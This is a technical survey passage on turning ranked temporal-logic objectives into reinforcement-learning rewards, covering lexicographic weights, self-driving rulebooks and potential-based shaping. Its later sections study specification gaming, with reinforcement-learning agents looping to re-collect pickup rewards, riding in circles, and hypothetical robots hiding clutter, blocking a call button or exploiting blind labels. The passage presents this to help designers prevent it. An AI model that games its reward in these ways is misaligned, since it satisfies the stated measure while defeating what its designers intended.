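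Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, even without continuity, a finite MDP with suitable discounting has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is lexicographically optimal from every starting state. With ordinary rewards, there is likewise an optimal policy of this kind.

### No reward ranks all policies correctly

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a corresponding result for reinforcement learning. They start with several rewards, one per objective, and a rule for ranking policies by their expected discounted totals. They look for a single reward that ranks all policies in the same order, including policies that choose actions at random. This reward must be Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action.

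Their Theorem 1 shows that if any such reward exists, then some weighted sum of the original rewards also works. This resembles the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Corollary 2 shows that no weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic ranking, except in degenerate cases. In those cases, the top-priority reward is enough by itself, because each lower-priority reward gives all policies the same value, ranks them exactly as the top one does, or ranks them in exactly the opposite order.

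The proof takes two policies that tie on the top objective but differ on the next. A scalar reward that expresses the ranking must never contradict the top objective, and an earlier theorem shows that any such reward must rank all policies exactly as the top objective does. The two policies therefore tie under the reward, even though the ranking places one above the other.

Suppose a robot can wait, make a safe delivery, or drive into a hazard zone, and avoiding the hazard has priority over delivering. Rewards of 100 for waiting, 101 for delivering and 0 for the hazard rank these actions correctly. But a policy that delivers with probability 99.5% and otherwise drives into the hazard zone has an expected reward of 0.995 × 101 ≈ 100.5. This is more than the reward for waiting, although the policy is less safe and should rank lower. Raising the rewards to 10,000 for waiting and 10,001 for delivering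 would correct this case, but the same error would return for any risk below about one in 10,000. For any three rewards that rank the actions correctly, the expected reward of the risky policy approaches that of a safe delivery as the risk shrinks, so at some point it exceeds the reward for waiting.

Using a reward machine to track history doesn't avoid the problem, because there is no history to track in this case. The product construction also turns a reward machine into a Markovian reward.

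Skalse and Abate require a reward to capture the whole ranking of policies. They concede that this standard is demanding, since for any single deterministic, memoryless policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal. They ask for the whole ranking because learners in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy.

### Weights that make the best policy right

Hahn and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.6 that, for a given finite MDP and ranked list of formulas, some set of weights makes the reward-maximising policy lexicographically optimal. The theorem concerns only which policy is optimal, so it does not conflict with Corollary 2. In the example above, always delivering is the best policy under both the ranking and the rewards.

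Their proof also shows that the weights rank every pair of deterministic, memoryless policies on the product MDP correctly. A finite MDP has finitely many such policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference between their satisfaction probabilities, and the designer can choose weights large enough to preserve the ranking at that difference. Randomized policies can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so no choice of weights is large enough to rank all of them correctly.

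Let p_min be the smallest nonzero difference between any two of these deterministic policies on any one requirement. The least important requirement gets a weight of 1, and each requirement above it gets at least (1 + 1/p_min) times the weight of the next one down. If p_min is 0.01, the factor is 101 and the weights for three requirements are 10,201, 101 and 1. A policy that loses 0.01 on the top requirement then loses 102.01 in reward, slightly more than the 102 it could gain by going from 0 to 1 on both of the others.

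To turn the weights into rewards, Hahn and colleagues add a tracker to the product MDP. The tracker records which requirements' automata have made an accepting transition since the agent last tried to claim a reward. When the agent tries to claim one, the run ends with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent receives the weights of all recorded requirements. Otherwise the tracker resets and the run continues. The agent therefore does best to wait until the tracker has recorded every requirement the agent can keep satisfying.

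As in the single-formula version, this overstates satisfaction probabilities by an amount that shrinks as ζ approaches 1. Large weights magnify the error. For the guarantee to hold, the sum of the weights times the error must stay below p_min, so with the weights above, the error must be less than one in a million.

### When the weights are too small, or too large

If the smallest difference, p_min, is really 0.001 instead of 0.01, losing 0.001 on the hazard requirement lowers the reward by 10.2, while satisfying the other two can still add up to 102. The agent then gives up safety for the patrol, which reverses the ranking. The correct weights would be 1,002,001, 1,001 and 1. But p_min depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and the designer can't tell from the reward that the weights are too small.

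Choosing very large weights to protect the priority order leaves the lower-priority requirements with little effect on the total reward. With weights of 10,201, 101 and 1, a policy that avoids the hazard but never patrols or charges earns 10,201 out of a possible 10,303, or 99% of the maximum. A learner that stops within 1% of the best reward may therefore ignore the second and third requirements entirely. Longer lists of requirements make this worse. With a dozen levels and a p_min of 0.01, the top weight is about 10²², and adding a reward of 1 to a number of that size in double-precision arithmetic leaves the number unchanged.

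The theorem also requires a finite number of deterministic policies, which rules out continuous actions. Suppose a robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, avoids the hazard with probability 1 − v² and completes its task with probability v. With safety ranked first, the lexicographic optimum is to stand still. With a weight of W on safety, the expected reward is W(1 − v²) + v, which is highest at v = 1/(2W) for any W of at least one half. Raising W slows the robot but never stops it. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the same effect in path planning, where a penalty on risk gives a shorter path through part of the unsafe region, while lexicographic optimisation gives one that goes around it.

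Designers can also get the weighting wrong in simpler ways. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to produce scientific ideas and scores each idea 0 or 1 on nine checklist items, five of them primary. Its "lexicographic" reward counts only the primary items if the idea meets at least four of them, and otherwise counts all nine. An idea that meets all five primary items therefore scores 5, while one that meets only three of them and all four secondary items scores 7. The paper counts all nine items in the latter case to provide more feedback early in training, but the resulting scores contradict the stated priority.

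### The same three formulas in different orders

Hahn and colleagues tested their method on a robot in a grid of 4 by 7 cells. The robot chooses a direction and moves one or two cells, each with probability 0.5 if there is room. It has three requirements:

- Patrol: visit fields 1 and 2 infinitely often, or fields 3 and 4 infinitely often.
- Safety: never enter a dangerous field.
- Charging: visit a charging field at some point.

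The formulas and the grid stayed the same, and only the priorities changed. The learned policies had these satisfaction probabilities:

| Priorities | Patrol | Safety | Charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, then safety, then charging | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Safety, then patrol, then charging | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Patrol first, safety and charging equal | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

When safety comes first, the robot tries to cross to fields 3 and 4. Half the time it lands in a cell where the only safe move is to push against the wall, and it stays there forever. When patrol comes first and safety second, it takes a route with a 25% risk of danger and heads for the charger only if it has already entered a dangerous field. By then it has permanently violated the safety requirement, so entering another dangerous field makes no difference. When safety and charging have equal weight, the robot accepts a 25-percentage-point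 drop in the probability of staying safe in exchange for a 75-point rise in the probability of charging.

If the designer had joined the formulas with "and", the third policy would have been the best of the three, because it has a 0.5 probability of satisfying all three requirements at once. The first two policies never do, because the first charges only after a safety violation and the second never charges.

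In a smaller, 4-by-4 grid, patrol and safety conflicted directly. When patrol had priority, the learned policy satisfied patrol with probability 1 and safety with probability 0, and giving safety priority reversed these probabilities. As with the risky crossing between stations A and B, the conjunction of the two requirements gives no reason to choose either policy.

These experiments are good evidence that the method works when the weights are suitable, because Hahn and colleagues checked the learned policies against the formulas instead of reporting reward. But they tuned the settings by hand. The two fully ranked runs on the larger grid used weights of 400, 20 and 1. By the rule, a factor of 20 is enough only for differences of at least about 5%. That may be enough in a grid where chance events are coin flips, but not in a warehouse where the robot slips once in a thousand crossings.

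### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

A designer can keep the requirements separate and compare whole outcomes instead of choosing weights. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy did this. Each rule gives a possible outcome a score of 0 if the car complies fully, and a higher score the more severe the violation. For example, a speed-limit rule can measure how long the car drives above 45 km/h, and a rule against hitting people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

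A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between them. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-priority rule. If the rules form a single ranked list, this is the lexicographic order. But the designer can also leave two rules unranked. For example, a car's rulebook might not rank staying in its lane against keeping its distance from an obstacle it is passing.

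When only the probability of satisfaction counted, the robot in the grid had no reason to avoid danger after its first violation. A rulebook measures the severity of a violation, so a car following one still has a reason to brake when a collision is inevitable. Censi and colleagues don't forbid any outcome, because sometimes every available outcome is catastrophic and the car has to pick the least bad one.

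In one test, Censi and colleagues fed the planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that gave it more room to slow down. When collisions for which the car was at fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, which avoided blame but made the collision faster. Censi and colleagues argue that such priorities should be set by regulations that follow a public debate, not by engineers.

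Rulebooks allow weighted sums only between rules of equal rank. Designers can also add a new rule at the bottom of the ranking, or set a priority between two rules that were not ranked against each other. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses an existing strict preference. Their production system had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups.

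A rulebook can keep the ranking only if the planner can predict the outcome of each manoeuvre and compare the outcomes rule by rule. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extends the approach to uncertain outcomes by giving each rule a measure of risk and an acceptable threshold. The planner compares policies by how far their risk exceeds each threshold. Policies within a rule's threshold tie on that rule, and lower-priority rules can then break the tie.

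The ranking also has to match what people want. *ScenicRules* (2026) compared a rulebook with human judgements of driving and repeatedly swapped the priorities of two rule groups when this improved agreement. The revised rulebooks matched the judgements significantly better than the original. Because the priorities were explicit, the researchers could correct them without changing the rules.

### A reward that keeps the ranking of trajectories

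*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) puts a ranked list of rules into one number, but it ranks trajectories instead of policies. On a single trajectory, each rule either holds or doesn't, so N rules give 2ᴺ possible combinations, which the paper orders lexicographically. Satisfying the lowest rule adds *a* to the reward, where *a* is slightly greater than 2. Satisfying the next rule up adds *a*², and so on. To break ties, the reward also includes the average robustness of all the rules, with each rule's robustness scaled to lie between −*a*/2 and *a*/2.

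For three rules and a = 2.01, the value that Veer and colleagues use, the rewards before the tie-breaker are:

| Rank | Rules satisfied | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 14.17 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 12.16 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 10.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 8.12 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 6.05 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.04 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.01 |
| 8 | none | 0 |

Each rule is worth more than all the rules below it combined, and the gaps are wide enough that the tie-breaker can't change the order. The earlier example needed a factor of 101, but about 2 is enough here because satisfaction on one trajectory is either 0 or 1, so the smallest nonzero difference is 1. With p_min = 1, Hahn and colleagues' formula, 1 + 1/p_min, gives exactly 2.

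The ranking no longer holds if the outcome is uncertain and the agent maximises the expected reward. Ignoring the tie-breaker, a policy that always satisfies rule 1 and nothing else earns 8.12. One that always satisfies rules 2 and 3 earns an expected 6.05 plus 8.12 times its probability of satisfying rule 1. This second policy has the higher expected reward even if it violates rule 1 in 74% of cases. Veer and colleagues assume that the planner knows how the car and everything around it will move, and leave uncertainty to future work.

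Their planner improves trajectories by following gradients, so it also has to smooth the sharp step between violation and satisfaction. It replaces the step with a steep S-shaped curve, which gives partial credit for a near miss. At a sharpness of 30, the value they use in an illustration, a trajectory that violates rule 1 by a scaled margin of 0.01 still earns 43% of that rule's reward. If it comfortably satisfies rules 2 and 3, it scores higher than a trajectory that satisfies only rule 1.

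Even with sharp steps, the reward barely reflects how serious a violation is. If a collision is unavoidable, rule 1 fails whatever the car does. A hard collision that keeps the car in its lane then ranks above a gentle one that takes it over the line. Under Censi and colleagues' rule about kinetic energy, the gentle one would rank higher.

In return, the planner is fast. Planning with a hierarchy of N rules can require up to 2ᴺ separate optimisations, but with this reward it takes two steps. The planner picks the best of 7,776 rough trajectories and then refines it, but it may not find the best trajectory overall. In simulated driving with six or seven rules, each plan took about 0.1 seconds. When a stationary car blocked the lane, the planner changed lanes if there was a gap, used the shoulder if there wasn't, and stopped if it was going slowly enough. It did this without new settings for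 each scenario. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) later used a gradient-based method that also turns ranked rules into a scalar.

### The case for a single number

Strict priority can misrepresent what people want. If every movement carries a tiny risk of entering the hazard zone, a robot that ranks safety strictly first should never move, whatever its deliveries are worth. Most warehouse owners would accept a one-in-a-billion risk for a year of deliveries, so their preferences satisfy continuity and a scalar reward can represent them. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that people may rarely have objectives they refuse to trade off in practice, and that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

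Weighted sums also tolerate estimation errors better than strict comparisons by priority. A strict comparison requires learning a separate value for each requirement and checking the values in order, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) does for an agent that must follow norms. But Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives*, point out that any noise in the top-priority estimate would then outweigh all real differences in the lower ones. If two policies are equally safe but the agent estimates their safety at 0.9900 and 0.9901, a strict comparison picks the second, even if only the first ever completes the patrol. With weights of 10,201, 101 and 1, the same error changes the total by about 1 and completing the patrol adds 101, so the agent correctly picks the first.

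## Dense rewards for partial progress and how agents exploit them

A reward can rank policies correctly and still be useless for learning if the agent almost never receives it. Many of the translations discussed so far give a reward only when the agent satisfies the formula or completes a round of it, and an untrained agent that moves at random may do neither in a million episodes. Designers therefore reward partial progress as well. Some forms of this extra reward provably leave the best policy unchanged, but with others, repeating the first step of a task gives the agent more reward than finishing it.

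### Why rewards for success alone are hard to learn from

Suppose a robot has to visit five stations in order. When it moves at random, it has a 5% chance of reaching the first station in an episode, and the same chance of getting from each station to the next. It therefore completes the tour about once in 20⁵ = 3.2 million episodes, and with a sixth station, about once in 64 million. All other episodes get a reward of 0, so the learning algorithm can't distinguish an episode that covered four stations from one that covered none.

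*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) compared learning with and without partial credit. Its tool, SPECTRL, turns task descriptions such as "reach q, then p, and avoid the obstacle" into rewards. Without partial credit, the learner couldn't improve until it happened to try a policy that completed every stage. This mattered most in tasks with three to five targets in sequence. With partial credit, the tool learned policies that succeeded at least 97% of the time on every benchmark task.

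Sparse rewards are even harder to learn from when the agent can earn other rewards in the meantime. In one test in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024), an agent had to keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region without entering a blue one. It also received small rewards for visiting purple patches, which were meant only for choosing among policies that satisfied the formula as well as possible. When the reward for satisfying the formula came only with each completed circuit, the agent earned about 103 from the purple patches and completed no circuits.

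### Why the robot keeps dropping the parcel

The obvious remedy is to reward each move that brings the automaton closer to acceptance. Suppose the delivery robot has to pick up a parcel at A and take it to B. The machine gives a reward of 1 for the pickup and 1 for the delivery. If the robot drops the parcel, the machine returns to "seek A" so the robot can try again.

The reset is sensible, but it lets the robot collect the first reward repeatedly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that drops the parcel and picks it up again every four steps earns

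1 + 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 25.4.

A robot that delivers the parcel earns 1 at A and a little less than 1 at B, so less than 2 in total. The robot therefore learns to keep dropping parcels.

A larger reward for delivery can fix this, but the designer has to know how large. If B is 20 steps from A, the delivery reward must be about 30, or about 60 if the robot can repeat the pickup every two steps. Raising the discount factor to 0.999, which would help keep the robot from taking risks to save time, increases the value of the four-step loop to about 250.

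In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm reported a similar failure, which Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They were training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination and gave it extra reward for progress. It learned to ride in circles, because it gained reward by approaching the destination and lost none by riding away.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that rules out such loops. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

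F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward by moving to a state with higher potential and loses that reward when it returns. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the extra rewards around any loop must add up to zero to avoid rewarding loops, and differences of potentials always do.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a run s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Over the first T steps, their discounted total is

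(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change its starting state, so the extra reward changes every policy's value by the same amount. It therefore doesn't change which policy is best or how the others rank.

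For the parcel robot, let the potential be 1 while it carries the parcel and 0 otherwise. The pickup now adds 0.99, each step of carrying adds −0.01 and dropping the parcel adds −1. If the robot carries the parcel for two steps before dropping it, the discounted total for one loop is 0.99 − 0.0099 − 0.0098 − 0.9703 = 0, so repeating the loop earns nothing.

The factor γ in the formula is easy to forget. Suppose the designer omits it and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with a true reward of 1 for delivery only and a potential of 10 for carrying. The robot then gains 10 at each pickup and loses 10 three steps later, when discounting makes the loss count for slightly less than the gain. Counted from the first pickup, looping forever is worth about 7.5, while delivering the parcel 20 steps later is worth only 2.6.

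Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a suboptimal policy optimal in some MDP. A designer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities therefore has no other safe way to add a bonus.

Potentials also work for limit-average rewards. With γ = 1, the total extra reward is the difference between two potentials, which averages to zero over an endless run. A designer can therefore add potentials to an optimality-preserving reward machine without losing that property. But potentials can't fix a reward that already didn't match the formula. In the example of the ledge and the corridor, shaping changes both values by the same amount, so the agent still takes the ledge.

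### What breaks the guarantee

If an episode ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, so the agent keeps whatever potential it has at the end. Suppose training episodes last 200 steps, and attempts to deliver the parcel succeed 90% of the time and otherwise destroy it. Ignoring discounting, a robot that attempts the delivery earns 0.9 on average. A robot that holds on to the parcel until time runs out keeps the 1 it gained at the pickup, so the agent learns never to deliver. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode, including those that run out of time, fixes this because the last step then takes back the 1.

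In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2023) overlook the second case. Their potential estimates how far the agent still has to travel through the remaining regions, ignoring walls. The agent earns a fixed reward for success, plus a reward at each step equal to the reduction in this distance. They state a theorem that the shaping preserves the maximum probability of satisfying the specification, but the potential is zero only in accepting states.

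Suppose the reward for success is 10, equal to the greatest distance on the map. One policy always gets stuck at distance 1 from the goal. Another succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise gets stuck at distance 10. Leaving out the starting distance, which is the same for both, the first policy earns −1 and the second earns 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. The agent chooses the policy that never succeeds, so the theorem is false as stated.

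The experiments were more encouraging. In one task, agents had to visit three corner regions of a 25×25 grid in order. Agents rewarded only for success learned nothing useful in 50,000 training iterations, while agents given the distance-based reward learned to satisfy the specification relatively quickly. Balakrishnan and colleagues directly measured whether agents satisfied the specification, so these results don't depend on the theorem.

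Bonuses and penalties unrelated to the formula can also change the best policy. Designers often subtract a small penalty at each step to discourage delay. In the warehouse with the 30-step safe route and the risky 5-step shortcut, a penalty of 0.01 per step changes the undiscounted values from 1 and 0.95 to 0.70 and 0.90. Any penalty above 0.002 per step makes the agent take the shortcut.

### A correct optimum can still be hard to reach

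Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial value estimates are raised in each state by that state's potential. Shaping is therefore an initial guess about which states are good. A good guess saves time, but the learner has to unlearn a bad one, and training may end before it does.

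Balakrishnan and colleagues found an example in a 16×16 grid. The agent could satisfy the specification by visiting A, B and D in that order, or C and then D. The second option takes fewer moves through the automaton, but walls made it a much longer path. An earlier method by Lavaei and colleagues bases its potential on the number of automaton moves left, so it drew agents towards C. These agents rarely satisfied the specification, and agents rewarded only for success did much better. The method also did poorly on a patrol between two regions.

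### Shaping from the reward machine itself

Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate a potential automatically. They treat the reward machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose any label, and compute the value of each machine state by value iteration. Value iteration repeatedly replaces a state's value with the highest available sum of reward and discounted next-state value, until the values stop changing. The potential is the negative of this value, and terminal states have potential 0.

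In their example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without breaking a decoration, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the potentials are −0.9 before the agent has coffee and −1 afterwards, which gives these rewards:

| Event | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering without coffee, per step | 0 | 0.09 |
| Picking up coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Wandering with coffee, per step | 0 | 0.1 |
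| Delivering coffee | 1 | 2 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1 |

The shaping provably preserves the optimal policy for the machine's discounted reward. Breaking a decoration at once earns 0.9, the same as wandering forever at 0.09 per step, since 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. But breaking a decoration gives ten times the immediate reward of a harmless step, and a learner that hasn't yet worked out the long-run value of wandering has only the immediate rewards to compare.

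Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that they can't give good and bad endings different potentials. But they chose the reversed sign themselves to encourage progress through the machine. With the opposite sign, the agent would be penalized 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration and about 0.1 per step for wandering, and the optimal policy would be the same.

In their gridworlds, shaping improved ordinary Q-learning and counterfactual experience but made the hierarchical method worse. They also tested a "water world", in which the agent steers a ball and must touch moving balls of other colours in a given order. When one agent had to learn ten such tasks, shaping made every method worse. One limitation is that the potential depends only on the machine's state, so it doesn't help the agent find its next target.

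### A hierarchy inside the potential

*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci et al., 2021) builds priorities into the potential. Its method, HPRS, sorts requirements into safety, target and comfort, in decreasing order of priority, and scores how well the current state meets each requirement. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which uses HPRS, describes the potential as a sum of these scores, each multiplied by the scores of all the more important requirements.

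Suppose the robot is outside the hazard zone, with scores of 1 for safety, 0.6 for its target and 0.8 for comfort. Its potential is 1 + 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 2.08. If it enters the hazard zone and its safety score falls to 0, all three terms become 0, however close it is to the target. During training, the robot therefore gets no reward for progress while it is in the hazard zone.

The extra reward is a difference of potentials, so it provably preserves the optimum as long as the potential is zero whenever an episode ends. This also means that the hierarchy has no effect on which policy is best. The robot loses 2.08 when it enters the hazard zone and gets it back, apart from discounting, when it leaves. If the underlying reward favours a route through the zone, HPRS doesn't change that. The priorities only guide learning, so the designer has to enforce them in some other way. The 2022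 paper does this by turning the safety requirements into constraints and using the potential only for target and comfort.

The hierarchy seems to work well as a guide. HPRS outperformed earlier approaches on five simulated control tasks, and the learned policies transferred to small real racing cars.

### Partial credit without potentials

SPECTRL instead scores each run once, when it ends. A run that completes the task always scores higher than one that doesn't, and among unfinished runs, one that reached a later stage scores at least as high as one that stopped earlier. Within a stage, the score depends on how close the robot came to the next stage. Because each run gets only one score, the robot can't collect reward repeatedly by looping.

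Jothimurugan and colleagues guarantee only for deterministic MDPs that this preserves the optimal policy. In stochastic MDPs, averaging over outcomes can reverse the order, as it does for Veer and colleagues' ranked rules. Suppose a completed run scores 0.5, a run that stops just short of the end scores −2.1, and a run that never gets past the first stage scores −4.5. A policy that completes the task 30% of the time and otherwise fails at the first stage averages −3.0. The agent therefore prefers a policy that always stops just short of the end, which averages −2.1 but never completes the task.

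Shah and colleagues designed cycle experience replay (CyclER) for endless tasks. It lists every path through the automaton from the start to an accepting state, and from one accepting state to the next. After each episode, it picks the path the agent got furthest along and gives a reward of 1/n for each completed transition, where n is the number of transitions in that path. In their example, an agent has visited the red region and then the green one, but not yet the yellow one. It would earn 1/3 twice on the path "red, then green, then yellow", but only 1/2 in total on a path that requires being in yellow and green at once after red, so CyclER uses the first path.

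Once a transition has earned a reward, it can't earn another until the agent next reaches an accepting state. Shah and colleagues show why with an automaton in which one transition belongs both to an accepting path and to a side loop that never reaches acceptance. Without the rule, an agent could collect unlimited reward by circling the side loop forever, like the robot that keeps dropping its parcel. The agent has to observe which transitions it has already used, which adds to its memory.

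CyclER preserves the optimum only approximately. Like Hahn and colleagues' "biased" discount, its discount factor γ applies only at visits to an accepting state. If runs that violate the formula make at most M such visits, and γ is at least (1 − ε)^(1/(M+1)), a policy that maximises the shaped reward comes within ε of the best satisfaction probability. For M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, γ has to be at least about 0.99999. The designer doesn't know M in advance and so can't calculate this bound, a problem shared by the other schemes that rely on a large enough parameter.

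The method was the only one to complete the task repeatedly in all three test environments. The agents had to circulate among coloured regions in the first two and press two buttons in turn while avoiding moving obstacles in the third. The average numbers of visits to an accepting state, for the best policies from five training runs, were:

| Reward for the formula | Flat world | Coloured zones | Buttons |
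|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Only at accepting states | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Only at accepting states, no other rewards | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Two robustness-based rewards also scored 0.0 in the last two environments. The proof doesn't cover the variant of CyclER that agents used there, which also rewards getting closer to the next transition. Visit counts don't show how often the agents violated the formula, because an agent that completes two rounds and then hits an obstacle is still counted as making two visits.

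### Rewarding the degree of satisfaction

In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2026) reward the agent at every step according to how fully it has satisfied the formula so far. They use a version of LTL for finite runs that gives each proposition a value between 0 and 1. Formulas combine these values through minima and maxima, as in STL robustness. Registers store the running minima and maxima, so the monitor can update the formula's value without keeping the whole history. Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the register always equals the formula's value on the run so far.

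The reward does not in general preserve the optimum; that theorem shows only that the monitor calculates the value correctly. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the value of *charge* rises from 0.2 to 1 as the robot approaches the charger. A one-way ramp leads in 5 steps to a spot beside the charger, where the value is 0.9 but a wall blocks the robot from charging. A corridor reaches the charger in 40 steps, and the value stays at 0.2 until the end. The total reward is about 5 × 0.2 + 95 × 0.9 = 86.5 for the ramp and 40 × 0.2 + 60 × 1 = 68 for the corridor, so the agent takes the ramp and never charges. A Boolean monitor, which gives 0 per step until the formula holds and 1 per step afterward, would give a total of 0 for the ramp and 60 for the corridor.

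The method does treat violations differently from delays. Once the robot breaks a safety requirement, the monitor replaces the reward at each remaining step of the episode with zero or a fixed penalty. The robot keeps what it has already earned, however, so if the replacement is zero, a violation near the end of an episode reduces its total reward very little.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared their quantitative monitor with a Boolean one and with hand-written rewards in 12 environments. It achieved higher average task completion than the Boolean monitor in 11 of them. The difference was largest in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum (95% against 5%). The quantitative monitor did worse only in Frozen Lake, a small gridworld with holes in the ice (59% against 62%). Adalat and Belardinelli observe that in small gridworlds, distance-based values can mislead the agent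 because they ignore obstacles. The hand-written rewards did better than the quantitative monitor in nine environments.

Task completion is scored between 0 and 1, and in at least one environment the score favours the quantitative monitor. In the cart-and-pole task, the score is the average of how near the cart is to its goal and how upright the pole is, the same two values on which the quantitative monitor bases its rewards. An agent that always gets close to the goal but never reaches it would therefore still score well.

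## Specification gaming through labels and loosely written formulas

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designer intended. An agent does this when it collects reward for being near its goal without ever reaching it, and so does a robot that keeps dropping its parcel to pick it up again. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, many of which satisfied the task as stated but not its purpose. It also describes a home robot that is supposed to minimise visible clutter and might hide things under tables. Translating the specification into a reward more accurately wouldn't help with that robot, because its reward may already match "no clutter is visible" perfectly.

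### Why almost any two rewards come apart

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward with a proxy, and call the pair hackable if one policy can score higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. If the pair is unhackable, a change of policy that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

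Their main result concerns stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. Over the set of all such policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. A proxy that is simpler than the true reward but still useful therefore always ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot's choice of rooms is deterministic, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that a change that raises the proxy value never lowers the true value. Any such change adds at least 1 to the proxy value, while no longer cleaning the kitchen subtracts at most 1 from the true value. This guarantee fails if the robot can choose randomly.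 Suppose it switches from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.1. The proxy value rises from 0 to 0.1, but the true value falls from 1 to 0.1.

The same thing happens in general because a policy's expected reward is linear:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. A small change to a stochastic policy can shift these counts in any direction the MDP allows. For each reward, a flat boundary separates the directions that raise the policy's value from those that lower it. If two rewards have different boundaries, some directions raise the policy's value under one reward and lower it under the other. The boundaries coincide only if the rewards rank all policies in the same order or in exactly the opposite order, and a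 pair with opposite orders is also hackable.

A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, and non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist for it. Keeping only the policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help, since that set still contains small changes in every direction.

The theorem applies directly to formulas whose truth is decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "charge within 200 steps". The probability of satisfying such a formula is an expected reward on a product MDP that also counts steps. Any non-constant reward on that MDP therefore either ranks all policies exactly by satisfaction probability or ranks some pair in the opposite order. Potential-based shaping causes no such reversal because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

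However, a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing reward as hackable if that reward gives a low value to a policy that would solve climate change, although no agent is likely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a hand-made proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

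### Finding the fault

To help locate the fault behind an exploiting run, we can check whether the run satisfies the formula under the detectors' labels and whether it would satisfy the formula if those labels were correct.

Suppose the delivery robot has three requirements: F delivered, G ¬hazard, and G(request → F delivered), which says that a delivery follows every request.

| What the robot does | Satisfied as labelled? | Satisfied with true labels? | Fault |
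|---|---|---|---|
| Drops its parcel again and again to collect the pickup reward, and never delivers it | no | no | translation |
| Reverses through the hazard zone, where its forward-facing camera can't see the floor markings | yes | no | labelling function |
| Parks in front of the call button, so nobody can request a delivery | yes | yes | formula |

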